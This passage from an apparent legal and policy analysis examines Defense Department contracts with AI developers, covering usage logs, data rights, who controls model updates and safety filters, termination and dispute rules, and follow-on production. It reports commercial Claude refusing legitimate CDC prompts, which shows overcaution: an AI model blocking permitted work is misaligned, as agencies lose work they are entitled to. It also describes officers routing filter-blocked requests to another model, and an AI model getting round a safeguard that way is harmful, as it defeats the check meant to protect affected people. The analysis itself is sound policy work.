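The main weakness of this option is that the department would hold the evidence of its own breaches. The agreement could require a system that reveals later changes to the logs, and treat unexplained gaps as a breach. The agreement should also cover records of human approval, which a log of prompts may not contain.

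An independent inspector could examine the same logs. The parties might choose the department's inspector general, a retired judge with a clearance, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department could object that an outsider would need access to secret programs, but inspectors general and GAO already review classified work. It could also object that an inspector might second-guess commanders, but one who only reports facts has no veto over operations. The clause in larger OTs that gives GAO access to records does not require GAO to check how the military uses a model. The agreement therefore has to specify the inspector's task, and a public body would have to agree to take it on.

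For most developers, the best arrangement is probably for the government to keep the logs, report totals every quarter, and let an inspector open the logs when the totals look wrong. This gives the developer usable evidence without letting its employees follow operations. If the department refuses, the developer can ask for a named official to certify compliance every year. A certificate is weak evidence, but the official would have a reason to ask questions before signing it.

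### When the government lacks the data it needs

The department can also end up with too little information. Tillipman argued in Washington Technology that buying AI on commercial terms makes it hard for the government to obtain audit rights, data protections and safeguards against lock-in (dependence on a supplier that is hard to replace). In the Brennan Center for Justice report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check proprietary AI systems and monitor their performance.

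Claude is an example of this dependence. In February 2026, it was the only model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

Data can make a supplier harder to replace even when a rival's model is just as good. Over a year, an intelligence office might write hundreds of reliable prompts, correct thousands of the model's answers and pay for a tuned version. If the vendor holds all this in its own format, the office has to start again when it switches to another vendor. The Department of Defense's OT guide warns that failing to obtain the necessary data and licences can raise a technology's lifetime cost. The government may have to buy them later, if they are available at all, or may be unable to hold a competition for production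 and upgrades.

The Pentagon has faced this problem with weapons for years. It needs rights to contractors' technical data to maintain its equipment, and GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) concluded that the department could plan for and manage those rights better. As of September 2026, GAO's recommendation that the department collect and share lessons about data rights was still open. The department expected to finish related guidance by June 2027.

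In a 2026 GAO review of AI purchases, officials at the Defense Department and three other agencies said their policies did not require them to collect lessons from such purchases. GAO said the agencies were therefore missing chances to reuse good contract terms on data rights and testing. All four agreed to change their policies.

In one example from that review, officials at the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote contract language for USAi, a federal AI service, setting expectations about data ownership and limiting vendors' access to chats, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Those terms protect privacy and keep the government in control of its records, but they also make it harder for a developer to detect misuse unless the contract adds another way to check.

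The DFARS directs officials buying cloud services under the FAR to plan for the return of data in a commercially available or open format and for contractor support during audits. Officials using an OT have to negotiate these terms, and they are likely to ask for them because the department's manual on acquiring technical data covers OTs as well as FAR contracts. *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, a summary by the law firm Burr & Forman, said contractors should expect demands for broader rights and more data.

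The department's May 2026 agreements for classified systems have made it less dependent on a single model. On August 31, it also added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). But the department can still be locked in to an integrator if the prompts, logs and corrected answers stay inside that company's product.

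A developer can offer to return all of these records in an open format without giving up its original model weights. The offer would weaken its bargaining position, because a department that can switch suppliers easily has less reason to accept restrictions. But it would also reduce the department's fear that a supplier could disrupt operations by withdrawing. The developer could ask for logs and audits in return.

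## Who controls model updates and safety filters

A developer that controls the filters around its model can stop a prohibited use without relying on anyone to obey a contract. Its control depends largely on who runs the model. Anthropic handed over a finished model and could not change it afterwards. OpenAI says it hosts its models itself and decides how their filters work.

### A model the developer hands over

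The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept its usage policy. Claude Gov has a looser policy. Its monitor cannot block prompts, so the only technical limit on a military user is what Anthropic trained into the model before delivery.

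Anthropic can't adjust that training later, because a deployed Claude model is static and the company can't patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Anthropic also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

This arrangement suits a military customer because a model that passed its tests in March will behave the same way in June, but it also leaves the model's flaws in place. If Anthropic discovered that a simple trick made Claude Gov explain how to produce a nerve agent, it could warn the department and offer a new version, but the flawed model would keep running until the department replaced it.

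### A model the developer hosts

OpenAI describes its February 2026 agreement as cloud-only, with a safety stack that the company runs. It says this lets it keep "running and updating classifiers" after deployment. It also says it will not supply models without safety training or install models on "edge devices" (machines in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer). OpenAI says it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, which fits its claim that it rejected a draft that called for "minimal refusal rates".

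Tillipman thought the safety stack might be OpenAI's most meaningful protection. A filter can block a prohibited use as it happens, while a contract dispute may take months or years to resolve.

Hosting also lets a developer withdraw a model quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic suddenly disabled two of its commercial models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. It was responding to a White House directive that banned foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic could not have disabled a copy of Claude Gov that it had already delivered. The suspension frustrated customers, which shows why a military command might hesitate to depend on a hosted model.

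The department's choices in early 2026 are hard to reconcile with that worry. The department signed with OpenAI, which advertised its ability to update its filters, days before Under Secretary Michael warned that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation. The department may have cared less about which companies had that control than about which company it expected to use it.

### How an update works under each arrangement

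Suppose a developer finishes a new model version that translates intercepted messages better. The table shows who controls each step, as far as the court record and OpenAI's published terms reveal it.

| Step | Claude Gov | OpenAI's hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the update | Anthropic, by training a new model; the department can request changes | OpenAI; the published terms give the department no right to demand an update |
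| Test it | Cloud providers and the department | Presumably OpenAI; the published terms require testing only for uses in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems |
| Refuse it | The department, by withholding approval | Unclear; OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the safety stack |
| Return to the old version | Probably the department, if its licence still covers that version | OpenAI has the technical means; the published terms do not say whether the department can require it |

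The cloud providers and the department evaluate new versions of Claude Gov by giving them prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing their behavior with model baselines and human responses.

If the new version refuses more requests, the department should find out before anyone relies on it. It might find that the model translates ordinary messages well but refuses to translate bomb-making instructions, which an intelligence analyst may need to read. The department can then ask Anthropic to retrain the model and keep using the old version in the meantime. Anthropic can decline to retrain it, but gains little because the old version still translates the instructions.

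If the new version refuses fewer requests, evaluators looking for useful answers could miss the problem and count the change as an improvement. Anthropic has to find the mistake before delivery because it cannot correct the model afterwards. The tests for every new version, like those for the prototype, should also include requests that the model must decline.

A hosted system can change in smaller steps. Replacing the model on a classified network probably requires a security review, but OpenAI might be able to adjust a classifier in a day. If the new classifier is too strict, it could block a translator's messages that the system accepted the day before. The translator cannot reinstall the old classifier, so the department would have to persuade OpenAI to restore the old settings.

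An important customer will complain when OpenAI's classifier blocks requests by mistake, but OpenAI may hear nothing when the classifier is too loose, because a user who gets an answer has no reason to report it. This imbalance can weaken filters over time, so a developer has to test for missed violations itself after every change.

The agreement should treat routine and urgent updates differently. For a routine update, the developer could give 30 days' notice, both sides could run the agreed tests, and the old version could stay available for another two months. If the developer has to close a dangerous loophole in a hosted system, it could make the change at once and explain it within a day.

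Once a developer has handed over a model, it needs the department's help to make an urgent update. The department could promise to test the replacement within two weeks and to stop using the old version for the affected tasks until then. The developer could also ask for the old version's licence to expire if the department misses the deadline, but the department might see that as a kill switch written into the contract.

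### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Suppose an officer asks OpenAI's system to rank enemy air-defense sites for strikes that a commander will approve one by one. The request is lawful, and OpenAI's published restrictions appear to permit it. But a classifier designed to detect attempts to direct autonomous weapons blocks it. That raises Tillipman's question of whether the "all lawful purposes" clause or OpenAI's control of its safety stack prevails.

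The department could argue that it bought the right to use the system for every lawful purpose and that the filter takes away part of that right. Hegseth's January 2026 memo shows that the department wants models without such constraints, but the memo is an instruction to officials and does not change what OpenAI agreed to.

OpenAI could reply that permission to use a product for any lawful purpose is not a promise that the product will perform every lawful task, and that the filters are part of the product the department bought. The clause also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might include the safety stack. But the department could answer that a recently updated classifier is not well established, and that the same clause mentions "operational requirements".

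OpenAI's reading seems slightly better, because the clause defines what the department may do without specifying what the system must do. The company would be in a much stronger position if the contract itself gave it "full discretion" over the safety stack, but that phrase comes from OpenAI's description of the deal and does not appear in the clauses it published.

ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government would let the company build its own safety stack and would not force it to override a model's refusal. If the contract says this, it mostly settles who controls model updates and safety filters. But Altman also told staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman took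 this to mean that the government tolerates the filters but is not obliged to accept them.

The department can also avoid a filter by using another model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September 2026. He said the main lesson was to have several models, and that users of Palantir's Maven system had tried both ChatGPT and Grok. If ChatGPT blocks a request, an officer on such a system may be able to give it to Grok. OpenAI's filter would still keep its own model out of the task, which is enough for a developer that only wants to avoid taking part, but it would not protect the people the task affects.

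A developer can settle the conflict in advance by having the contract say that a block by the safety stack does not breach the "any lawful use" clause. The department would have good reason to ask for something in return, because a developer with unlimited discretion over its filters could use them to impose a restriction it had failed to win in negotiations, such as a ban on all help with targeting.

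A reasonable compromise would limit the filters to an agreed list of purposes, such as enforcing the contract's restrictions and preventing help with biological weapons. The developer could also keep cleared staff on call to review suspected mistaken blocks within a few hours and, if the filter was wrong, exempt the affected unit from it while engineers fixed the problem.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

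In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The refusals show how a mistaken block can be repaired and later used against the developer. The court did not identify the prompts, but a disease-control agency may need to ask about dangerous pathogens in ways that would look suspicious from a member of the public.

When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to adapt the model's use to the CDC's "mission and expertise". The court found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

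The repair took some time. In emails with Michael that began in December 2025, Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company, so even a small failure can damage a developer's reputation for reliability.

The agency and Anthropic could probably have found the problem earlier by testing the model on the agency's ordinary work before launch. A contract can require such a test, specify which model version the agency will receive, and name a contact for refusals. If the agency gets the model through a partner, the partner also needs to agree to help, because it may control some settings.

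### Google's reported terms

Google seems to have given up much of the control that OpenAI says it kept. Tom's Hardware reported that Google amended its existing contract on April 27, 2026, to let the department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The public knows the terms mainly through a report by The Information, a technology news outlet.

The amendment requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's claim to full discretion. The word "assist" suggests that the government decides what to change and Google helps. The reported wording doesn't let Google refuse an adjustment, although the full agreement might.

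The clause covers settings and filters, so Google could argue that it does not have to retrain Gemini to remove refusals it trained into the model. The government could also use the clause to make a filter stricter, for example if a command wanted to stop its staff from searching for Americans by name.

CGTN (2026) reported that the agreement also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". If Google refused to loosen a filter that blocked targeting requests, the department could call the refusal a veto. Google could reply that commanders can still make the decision without Gemini, but the duty to assist would weaken that argument.

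The reported limits on use are also weak. The parties agree that Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used" for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and a statement of what a product is intended for may not bind the customer. The oversight condition could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the text would allow mass surveillance that a person supervised.

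Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism fits the reported wording, though unpublished terms could be firmer.

A developer that has to accept a similar clause can still narrow it. It could exempt certain filters, such as those against biological weapons, and require a written request from a named official for any other change. Each adjustment could expire when the task ends, so a filter loosened for one operation does not stay loose for everyone. Both sides should also keep a record of the requests. If the model later helped with a prohibited use, the record would show whether the department had asked for the change that allowed it.

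### The October 2026 guidance on model behavior

On October 20, 2026, Pentagon buyers gained another way to ask about filters when John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, issued guidance on two principles from President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI". "Truth-seeking" requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

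Harper reported that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of a particular purchase. He supplied three templates: a memo in which the office that needs the model chooses what information to require, instructions to vendors on what to submit, and language for the contract's statement of work.

The requirements come from a White House budget office memo by its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. At a minimum, agencies must request:

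- the developer's usage policy;
- summary documents on the model, system or data, which often cover training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency whose planned use calls for more information can also request details of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each user's request), the types of output the filters restrict, and the results of bias tests. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

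The memo mostly gives buyers rights to information. It does not set a maximum refusal rate or let a buyer order a developer to remove a filter. But agencies must make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that they can terminate it for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The vendor might also have to pay for removing the model, according to PolicyRisk's *White House Bans 'Woke AI' from Twisting Facts in Government Tools*.

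The neutrality principle is the greater threat to safety filters. An official could call a refusal to help with mass surveillance an ideological judgment by the developer. This is realistic, because Trump called Anthropic "woke" and Hegseth complained of "the ideological whims of Big Tech" when they excluded the company over its two restrictions. The developer could answer that a refusal is not partisan if it applies to every user, whatever their politics. It could also explain its refusals in the user guide and rely on the exception for judgments that users can readily see.

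Truth-seeking is easier to reconcile with filters, since a model that openly declines a request has not given a false answer. A filter that quietly substitutes a vague or incomplete answer is harder to defend, so a developer should make sure that its system tells users when it has blocked something.

Both principles leave a lot to interpretation. In August 2026, the privacy organization EPIC (2026) and three other groups called the requirements "ill-defined" and urged the General Services Administration to remove them from its draft AI clause. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by asking the department to attach the test questions it will use to judge compliance.

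Vought's memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The requirements may therefore be optional on many of the classified networks where disputes about filters matter most. The memo does not mention other transactions (OTs), so a developer with a prototype agreement should ask whether the department intends to add the requirements to it. Agencies should add them to existing contracts, where practicable, before exercising an option to extend.

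The memo could help developers in two ways. It asks agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, which gives both sides a starting point for a notice period before updates. It also lets agencies ask a vendor that sells another company's model to disclose any classifiers, system prompts or fine-tuning it has added. A developer that sells through an integrator could ask for a copy of that disclosure to learn whether the integrator has changed how the model responds.

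## Ending the agreement and settling disputes

If a developer has no filters, or its filters miss a prohibited use, it has to rely on the contract. How soon it can act depends on whether the contract falls under the FAR or is an other transaction (OT).

### How the government ends a FAR contract

The government can end almost any FAR contract when it decides that doing so is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. This is called termination for convenience, and the contractor has no equivalent right. The contractor recovers the cost of the work it has done and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract.

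A contractor can challenge such a termination by showing that the government acted in bad faith, but Blank Rome's *Disagreeing with the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit and Two District Courts* describes this as a high burden. PubKGroup's *COFC Attempts to “Break the Sisyphean Cycle” of Its Jurisdiction* reports that contractors for USAID, the foreign aid agency, got past the first stage when the Court of Federal Claims found they had properly pleaded that the agency's mass terminations were improper. A developer that lost a contract after enforcing a restriction could try the same argument, but the Defense Department would probably answer that it simply wanted a supplier without the restriction.

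In a termination for default, the government ends the contract because the contractor failed to perform. It usually sends a cure notice first, which gives the contractor time, often ten days, to fix the problem. A contractor in default may have to pay the government's extra cost of buying the work elsewhere, and the default can hurt its chances of winning later contracts. If a court finds that the default was unjustified, it normally treats the termination as one for convenience, so the contractor gets money but does not get the contract back.

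A developer that switches off its model over a suspected breach risks termination for default, because it has stopped delivering what it sold. Courts uphold such terminations for failures of service. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a contractor's challenge to an appeals court ruling that the Navy could cancel its contract over staffing failures, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Review Of Navy Contract Termination Suit*.

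| | Negotiated FAR contract | Commercial contract (FAR Part 12) | OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaves for its own reasons | At any time; it pays costs and profit on finished work | At any time; it pays a share of the price that matches the finished work, plus reasonable termination charges | As the agreement provides |
| Government leaves because the developer failed | Termination for default | Termination for cause, which works in much the same way | As the agreement provides |
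| Developer leaves | No standard right | No right in the standard clause; an attached licence may give one, but it could conflict with the duty to keep performing | As the agreement provides |
| Service during a dispute | The developer keeps performing | The developer keeps performing | As the agreement provides |
| Who decides a dispute | The contracting officer, then a board or court | The same | Whoever the agreement names, then probably the Court of Federal Claims |

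### The duty to keep performing

The standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved. It usually covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which traditionally means disputes that can be settled under another clause of the contract. A developer could argue that a serious breach by the government falls outside this wording and releases the developer from the contract. But the department can use a broader version of the clause that also covers claims "relating to" the contract, and it is likely to do so when it considers the service essential.

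Stopping is risky even under the narrower wording. If a court later decides that the department's breach was minor, or that there was none, the developer will have broken the contract by stopping. A developer selling under the FAR should therefore ask for a clause that expressly permits it to suspend service for a defined breach.

### Claims under the Contract Disputes Act

Suppose a developer with a FAR contract learns that a command is using its model to profile Americans, which the contract forbids. Under the Contract Disputes Act, it would proceed as follows:

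1. It sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If it wants more than $100,000, it must certify the claim.
2. The contracting officer has 60 days to decide, but can set a later date for a large claim. Other officials may also need time to review it. The Air Force's *Subpart 5333.2*, for example, requires legal advice before a final decision and a specialist review if the dispute concerns intellectual property.
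3. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal within 90 days to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears the department's contract disputes, as Gibson Dunn (2018) explained. It can instead sue in the Court of Federal Claims, generally within a year, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2025).
4. The board or court decides the case, often years after the use began.

The developer may struggle to show that the profiling cost it any money, but the Act also covers claims about what a contract means. The developer could therefore ask for a decision that its license forbids the profiling. That suits a safety term better than a claim for damages, and a ruling in the developer's favor would make it hard for the department to continue. Getting the ruling would still take months at best.

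A developer that sells through an integrator must rely on the integrator to bring such a claim, and the integrator may not want to sue its own customer. In November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review a dispute over software for the Army's veterinary records. An appeals court had held that the subcontractor failed to present a valid contract claim, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Review DOD, Subcontractor Software Feud*. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the integrator to pass on the developer's claims and to let the developer suspend access to the model.

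### What an OT has to spell out

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTs. The Department of Defense's 2023 OT guide says there is therefore "no statutory process for resolving disagreements" about an agreement's terms or performance. MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions* still refers officials to this guide.

The guide recommends that an OT set out when each side may terminate, how much notice it must give and how to calculate any final payment. It says a company might want to leave if, for example, the technology's expected commercial value no longer justifies the investment or the government fails to act in time. It does not mention the government breaking a restriction on use, so a developer should bring its own draft of a clause that covers this. If an official objects that the clause is unusual, the developer can cite the guide, which advises officials to assume a practice is allowed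 if it serves the government's interest and no law, regulation or executive order forbids it.

The draft should cover at least these points:

- **Notice.** Which official receives a complaint, and how the developer can describe a breach without revealing classified information.
- **Cure.** How long the department has to correct the problem, and whether it must stop the disputed use in the meantime.
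- **Suspension.** Which users or tasks the developer may cut off, and how soon.
- **Exit.** Which breaches allow the developer to leave, and when the department's licence ends.
- **Payment.** What the department still owes if the developer leaves over a breach.

Some of the guide's other suggestions could work against the developer. It advises officials to consider deadlines for raising disagreements, and defenses that a company might lose by delaying. A developer may not hear about a classified use for a year, so any deadline should start when it learns of the breach. The guide also suggests the government might recover its investment after a termination. The agreement should rule that out when the government's breach caused the termination.

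The guide also says the government may need a right to change terms on its own, for example to meet critical requirements. It advises officials to settle how such a change would affect the company's payment, but more money would not restore a ban on surveillance that the change had removed. The developer should exclude safety terms from this power or reserve a right to leave the agreement if the department changes them.

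If an OT has no exit clause, a developer could argue that a serious breach releases it under ordinary contract law. But courts have decided very few cases about breached OTs, so relying on this argument would be a considerable risk.

### Which court hears an OT dispute

A developer that sues over a broken OT will probably have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the federal government. The court's authority comes from the Tucker Act, which lets people sue the government over contracts. The Public Contracting Institute took the same view in its 2023 training slides and added that the boards of contract appeals probably cannot hear these cases.

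The main precedent comes from a long dispute between Spectre, an Ohio sensor company, and NASA, which has its own authority to make OTs. Spectre sought $47 million, alleging that NASA had broken an OT and a related licence. Morrison Foerster (2017) reported that in June 2017 a court held for the first time that a company could seek damages for the government's breach of an OT. The law firm thought the decision was correct but too short and narrow to be a strong precedent.

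In August 2025, the court rejected Spectre's claims without a trial. Morrison Foerster (2025) described the case as much like any other contract dispute. The court found that NASA had met its obligations before ending the agreements, according to Lotshaw's *NASA Gets Sensor Co.'s Patent Deal Breach Claims Tossed* (2025). Spectre appealed, but both sides agreed to drop the appeal and the Federal Circuit dismissed it that December (*Spectre Corp. v. United States*, 2025), so no appeals court ruled on whether the 2017 decision was right. The case had lasted nine years, longer than most AI models stay in use.

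Judges disagree more about bid protests, in which a company challenges how the government chose a supplier. In the Court of Federal Claims' *Raytheon Company v. United States* (2025), Judge Armando Bonilla called the court the "de facto forum" for protests about the department's OTs. Raytheon had objected when the Missile Defense Agency dropped its interceptor and continued with Northrop Grumman's. Raytheon won the right to be heard but lost the case in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northrop Grumman, US Defeat Raytheon’s Missile System Protest* (2025).

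That same month, Judge Richard Hertling of the Court of Federal Claims took a narrower view in *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (2025), a protest about how the Army ran the prototype phase of a business software program. He acknowledged that the question had no definitive answer. Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Specifies “Jurisdictional Blackout” During OT Prototype Phase* (2025) describes his approach as leaving a gap in the court's authority while companies build their prototypes. Bell notes in *The Telesto Decision* that the ruling does not bind other judges and that some disputes from this phase may belong in a federal district court.

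In November 2026, another judge ruled that the court could hear some protests involving other transaction (OT) agreements. Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* called the ruling the court's broadest claim of authority yet.

These rulings matter to a developer that loses an award to a less restrictive rival, or wins one that a rival challenges. *Spectre* is more relevant to a developer whose customer has broken a surveillance ban, because that developer has a breach claim.

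### What $200 million is worth in a dispute

OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement has a ceiling of $200,000,000. By early 2026, the public record showed that the government had obligated $1,999,999:

$1,999,999 ÷ $200,000,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent.

The department has not committed the remaining $198,000,001. Any payments through an unpublished contract would change these figures.

Suppose OpenAI has completed and been paid for $1,500,000 of work when it discovers that the department has broken the surveillance ban. It leaves the agreement and sues. The remaining committed work is worth $499,999, and OpenAI might recover that amount minus what it saved by not finishing.

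It would struggle to claim any of the other $198 million. According to the OT guide, optional milestones become part of an agreement only when the government exercises and funds them. Raytheon's agreement similarly gave the Missile Defense Agency "unilateral discretion" to continue or stop by deciding whether to exercise options.

The obligated amount does not automatically cap damages, but OpenAI would have to prove any larger loss. The people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm, and OpenAI could not recover damages for them. If OpenAI stayed in the contract and the department paid every invoice, its provable loss might be close to zero. Damages would therefore do little to deter a breach.

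The small commitment also makes it easy for either side to leave. The department can let the agreement run out without accusing OpenAI of anything. If OpenAI left, it would give up less than $500,000 in committed payments, but it would also lose its chance at the rest of the $200 million. That chance gives the department leverage as long as OpenAI wants more work, and it may discourage the company from complaining about a questionable use.

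OpenAI's leverage depends more on how hard its model is to replace, since the delays and retraining from losing it could cost a command far more than $2 million. But the more the department depends on a model, the harder it will probably resist a withdrawal.

A developer could ask for a fixed payment each time the department breaches the agreement, so that it wouldn't have to prove a loss. The department would probably refuse, since it would have to set money aside for its own misconduct. The developer could more realistically ask for full payment for the current milestone if it leaves because of a breach.

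### OpenAI's claim that it could terminate

OpenAI said that, "as with any contract", it could terminate its agreement with the government if the government broke it. It added that it did not expect this to happen.

A FAR contract would normally require OpenAI to keep performing, so the comparison with "any contract" is too simple. The released documents indicate that OpenAI's classified work falls under an OT, which is better for the company because the parties could have agreed on a right to leave. But OpenAI has not published a termination clause. If the agreement has none, OpenAI would have to rely on the uncertain argument that a serious breach by the government released it.

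OpenAI would also have to discover the breach and prove it. Its published restrictions mostly refer to existing law, but Tillipman pointed out in Washington Technology that repeating a legal duty in a contract can still change the remedies. For example, OpenAI generally could not sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could argue that an unconstitutional search broke a promise the department had made to OpenAI. The department would probably reply that the search was lawful, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to end the agreement before a court had settled the question.

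OpenAI hosts its models, so it could switch them off, but that ability does not make a shutdown lawful, and the government might respond with more than a lawsuit. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement, and concluded that a developer may be unable to terminate an agreement for national security work.

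OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible, but it will remain unproven until the company publishes the clause that lets it leave.

### Stopping a prohibited use in time

Tillipman's broader objection is that termination comes too late. If a command uses a model to help choose targets without the human review that the contract requires, people may die before the developer learns of it. Termination would then prevent only later violations. Faster remedies could at least keep the prohibited use from becoming routine.

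An injunction, a court order to stop the use, is the least realistic of these remedies. According to Dorsey & Whitney, the Court of Federal Claims has no general authority to issue one, although it can do so in a bid protest. A developer therefore probably could not persuade the court to block a banned use, even though a rival could persuade it to block the developer's new award. The parties can't change this by contract, because only Congress can give a court the power to hear a case against the government.

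Federal district courts can issue injunctions, but the government argues that contract disputes do not belong there, and judges are still divided about where the boundary lies. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (July 2026) reported that a federal court in Illinois had kept jurisdiction over a case about terminated grants. A developer has a better chance in district court if it can show that the government violated a statute or the Constitution, as Anthropic did when it challenged its exclusion. Its case is much weaker if it is trying to enforce a surveillance ban that exists only in a contract.

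The department will probably refuse to give the developer a general right to switch the model off, but it might accept a clause that lets the developer suspend one account or one type of task after giving notice, with an exception for operations already under way. If the developer has handed the model over, the department has to carry out the suspension.

Fast escalation is the easiest term to get, since the OT guide already recommends an escalation process with set response times. A developer could propose this schedule:

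- Within 24 hours of a complaint, a named official with access to the records responds, and the command pauses the disputed use.
- Within five days, a senior official and a company executive with a security clearance try to settle the matter.
- Within 15 days, a neutral expert with a clearance gives an opinion.
- If the expert finds a breach and the department continues the use, the developer may suspend service for that task or begin to leave.

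The pause is the most important part, because without it the department could continue the disputed use for the full 15 days. If the department insists on an exception for emergencies, the developer could accept one on the condition that a senior officer approves each use of it in writing and that each approval expires after a few days. Making the expert's opinion advisory would avoid the question of whether the agency has authority to accept binding arbitration.

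The parties could also realistically agree on a shutdown period. The developer might promise to supply the model for 90 days after giving notice, or longer for systems that are hard to replace, but the prohibited use would have to stop on the first day. The shutdown period would give the department time to move its work to another supplier and less reason to force the developer to stay. A developer that can wait longer can decline to renew, as Google did when it left Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon AI program.

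If the prototype leads to a FAR production contract, the Contract Disputes Act applies to that contract, and the standard disputes clause again requires the developer to keep performing.

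## Moving from prototype to production

A safety term in a prototype agreement applies only to work under that agreement. To keep using the model after a successful pilot, the Defense Department needs a legal basis, and the one it chooses determines whether the term survives. It can make a follow-on production award, sign a new contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), or buy the model as part of an integrator's product. It can also extend and enlarge the prototype agreement, as it did with OpenAI, so that pilot use becomes routine without a production award.

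### The test for follow-on production

The department normally has to hold a competition before it buys something in quantity, but follow-on production is an exception. The U.S. Code defines it as a contract or other transaction (OT) "to produce, sustain, or otherwise implement the results" of a successfully completed prototype project, for continued or expanded use. For a language model, that could mean keeping a pilot running at one command or opening it to a million people.

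Under section 4022, as Congress amended it through December 2024, the department may skip the competition if two conditions hold:

- it used competitive procedures to select the participants in the prototype agreement;
- the participants successfully completed the prototype project.

The first condition depends on what the department did before the pilot began, so neither side can fix it later. HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 agreement as competed, which suggests it would meet the condition.

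The second condition leaves more to judgment because the law sets no measure of success. The criteria in the agreement therefore matter a great deal, including whether they reward or penalize the model's refusals.

If the department expects follow-on production to cost more than $100 million, including options, one of a few senior officials must determine in writing that the production is essential to "critical national security objectives" and notify the congressional defense committees. A production award as large as the $200 million ceilings that CDAO announced in 2025 would cross this threshold. The notice covers the official's determinations, though, so legislators would not necessarily learn what the agreement allows the military to do with the model.

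Section 4022 allows a prototype agreement to provide for a production award, but it does not require the department to make one or to keep any of the prototype's terms if it does.

The department can also buy commercial products without a second competition under a separate authority. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress widened the department's authority to award sole-source production contracts after it has chosen a supplier through a competitive general solicitation. The authority used to cover only "innovative" commercial products and services, but now covers any commercial product or service. Officials still have to justify the award. Congress may change the OT rules too. *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, an early version of the House defense bill, lists a section titled "Amendment to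 Other Transaction Authority".

### One restriction on three routes

Suppose a prototype agreement with a military command bars the department from using the model to track or profile U.S. persons without a court order. The agreement also lets an inspector read the usage logs and lets the developer suspend an account after a confirmed breach. The pilot gives the model to 500 analysts, who like it, and the department now wants it for 50,000 people.

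The article is most likely to carry over if the next award is a production OT. The parties will probably reuse much of the prototype's text, because they have already argued over it. But a production OT is a new agreement, and under Hegseth's January 2026 order, officials must ask for "any lawful use" in it. The article is certain to carry over only if the prototype's follow-on clause requires it. That clause could require any follow-on award to include the articles on use, logs and suspension unless both parties agree otherwise.

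The department could still avoid the clause by holding a new competition, so the developer's leverage to keep it depends largely on how much time the department would save by not competing the work. For example, Space Force officials told GAO that they had considered a prototype OT for a missile-warning software project because it could let them move straight into production, which would save significant time.

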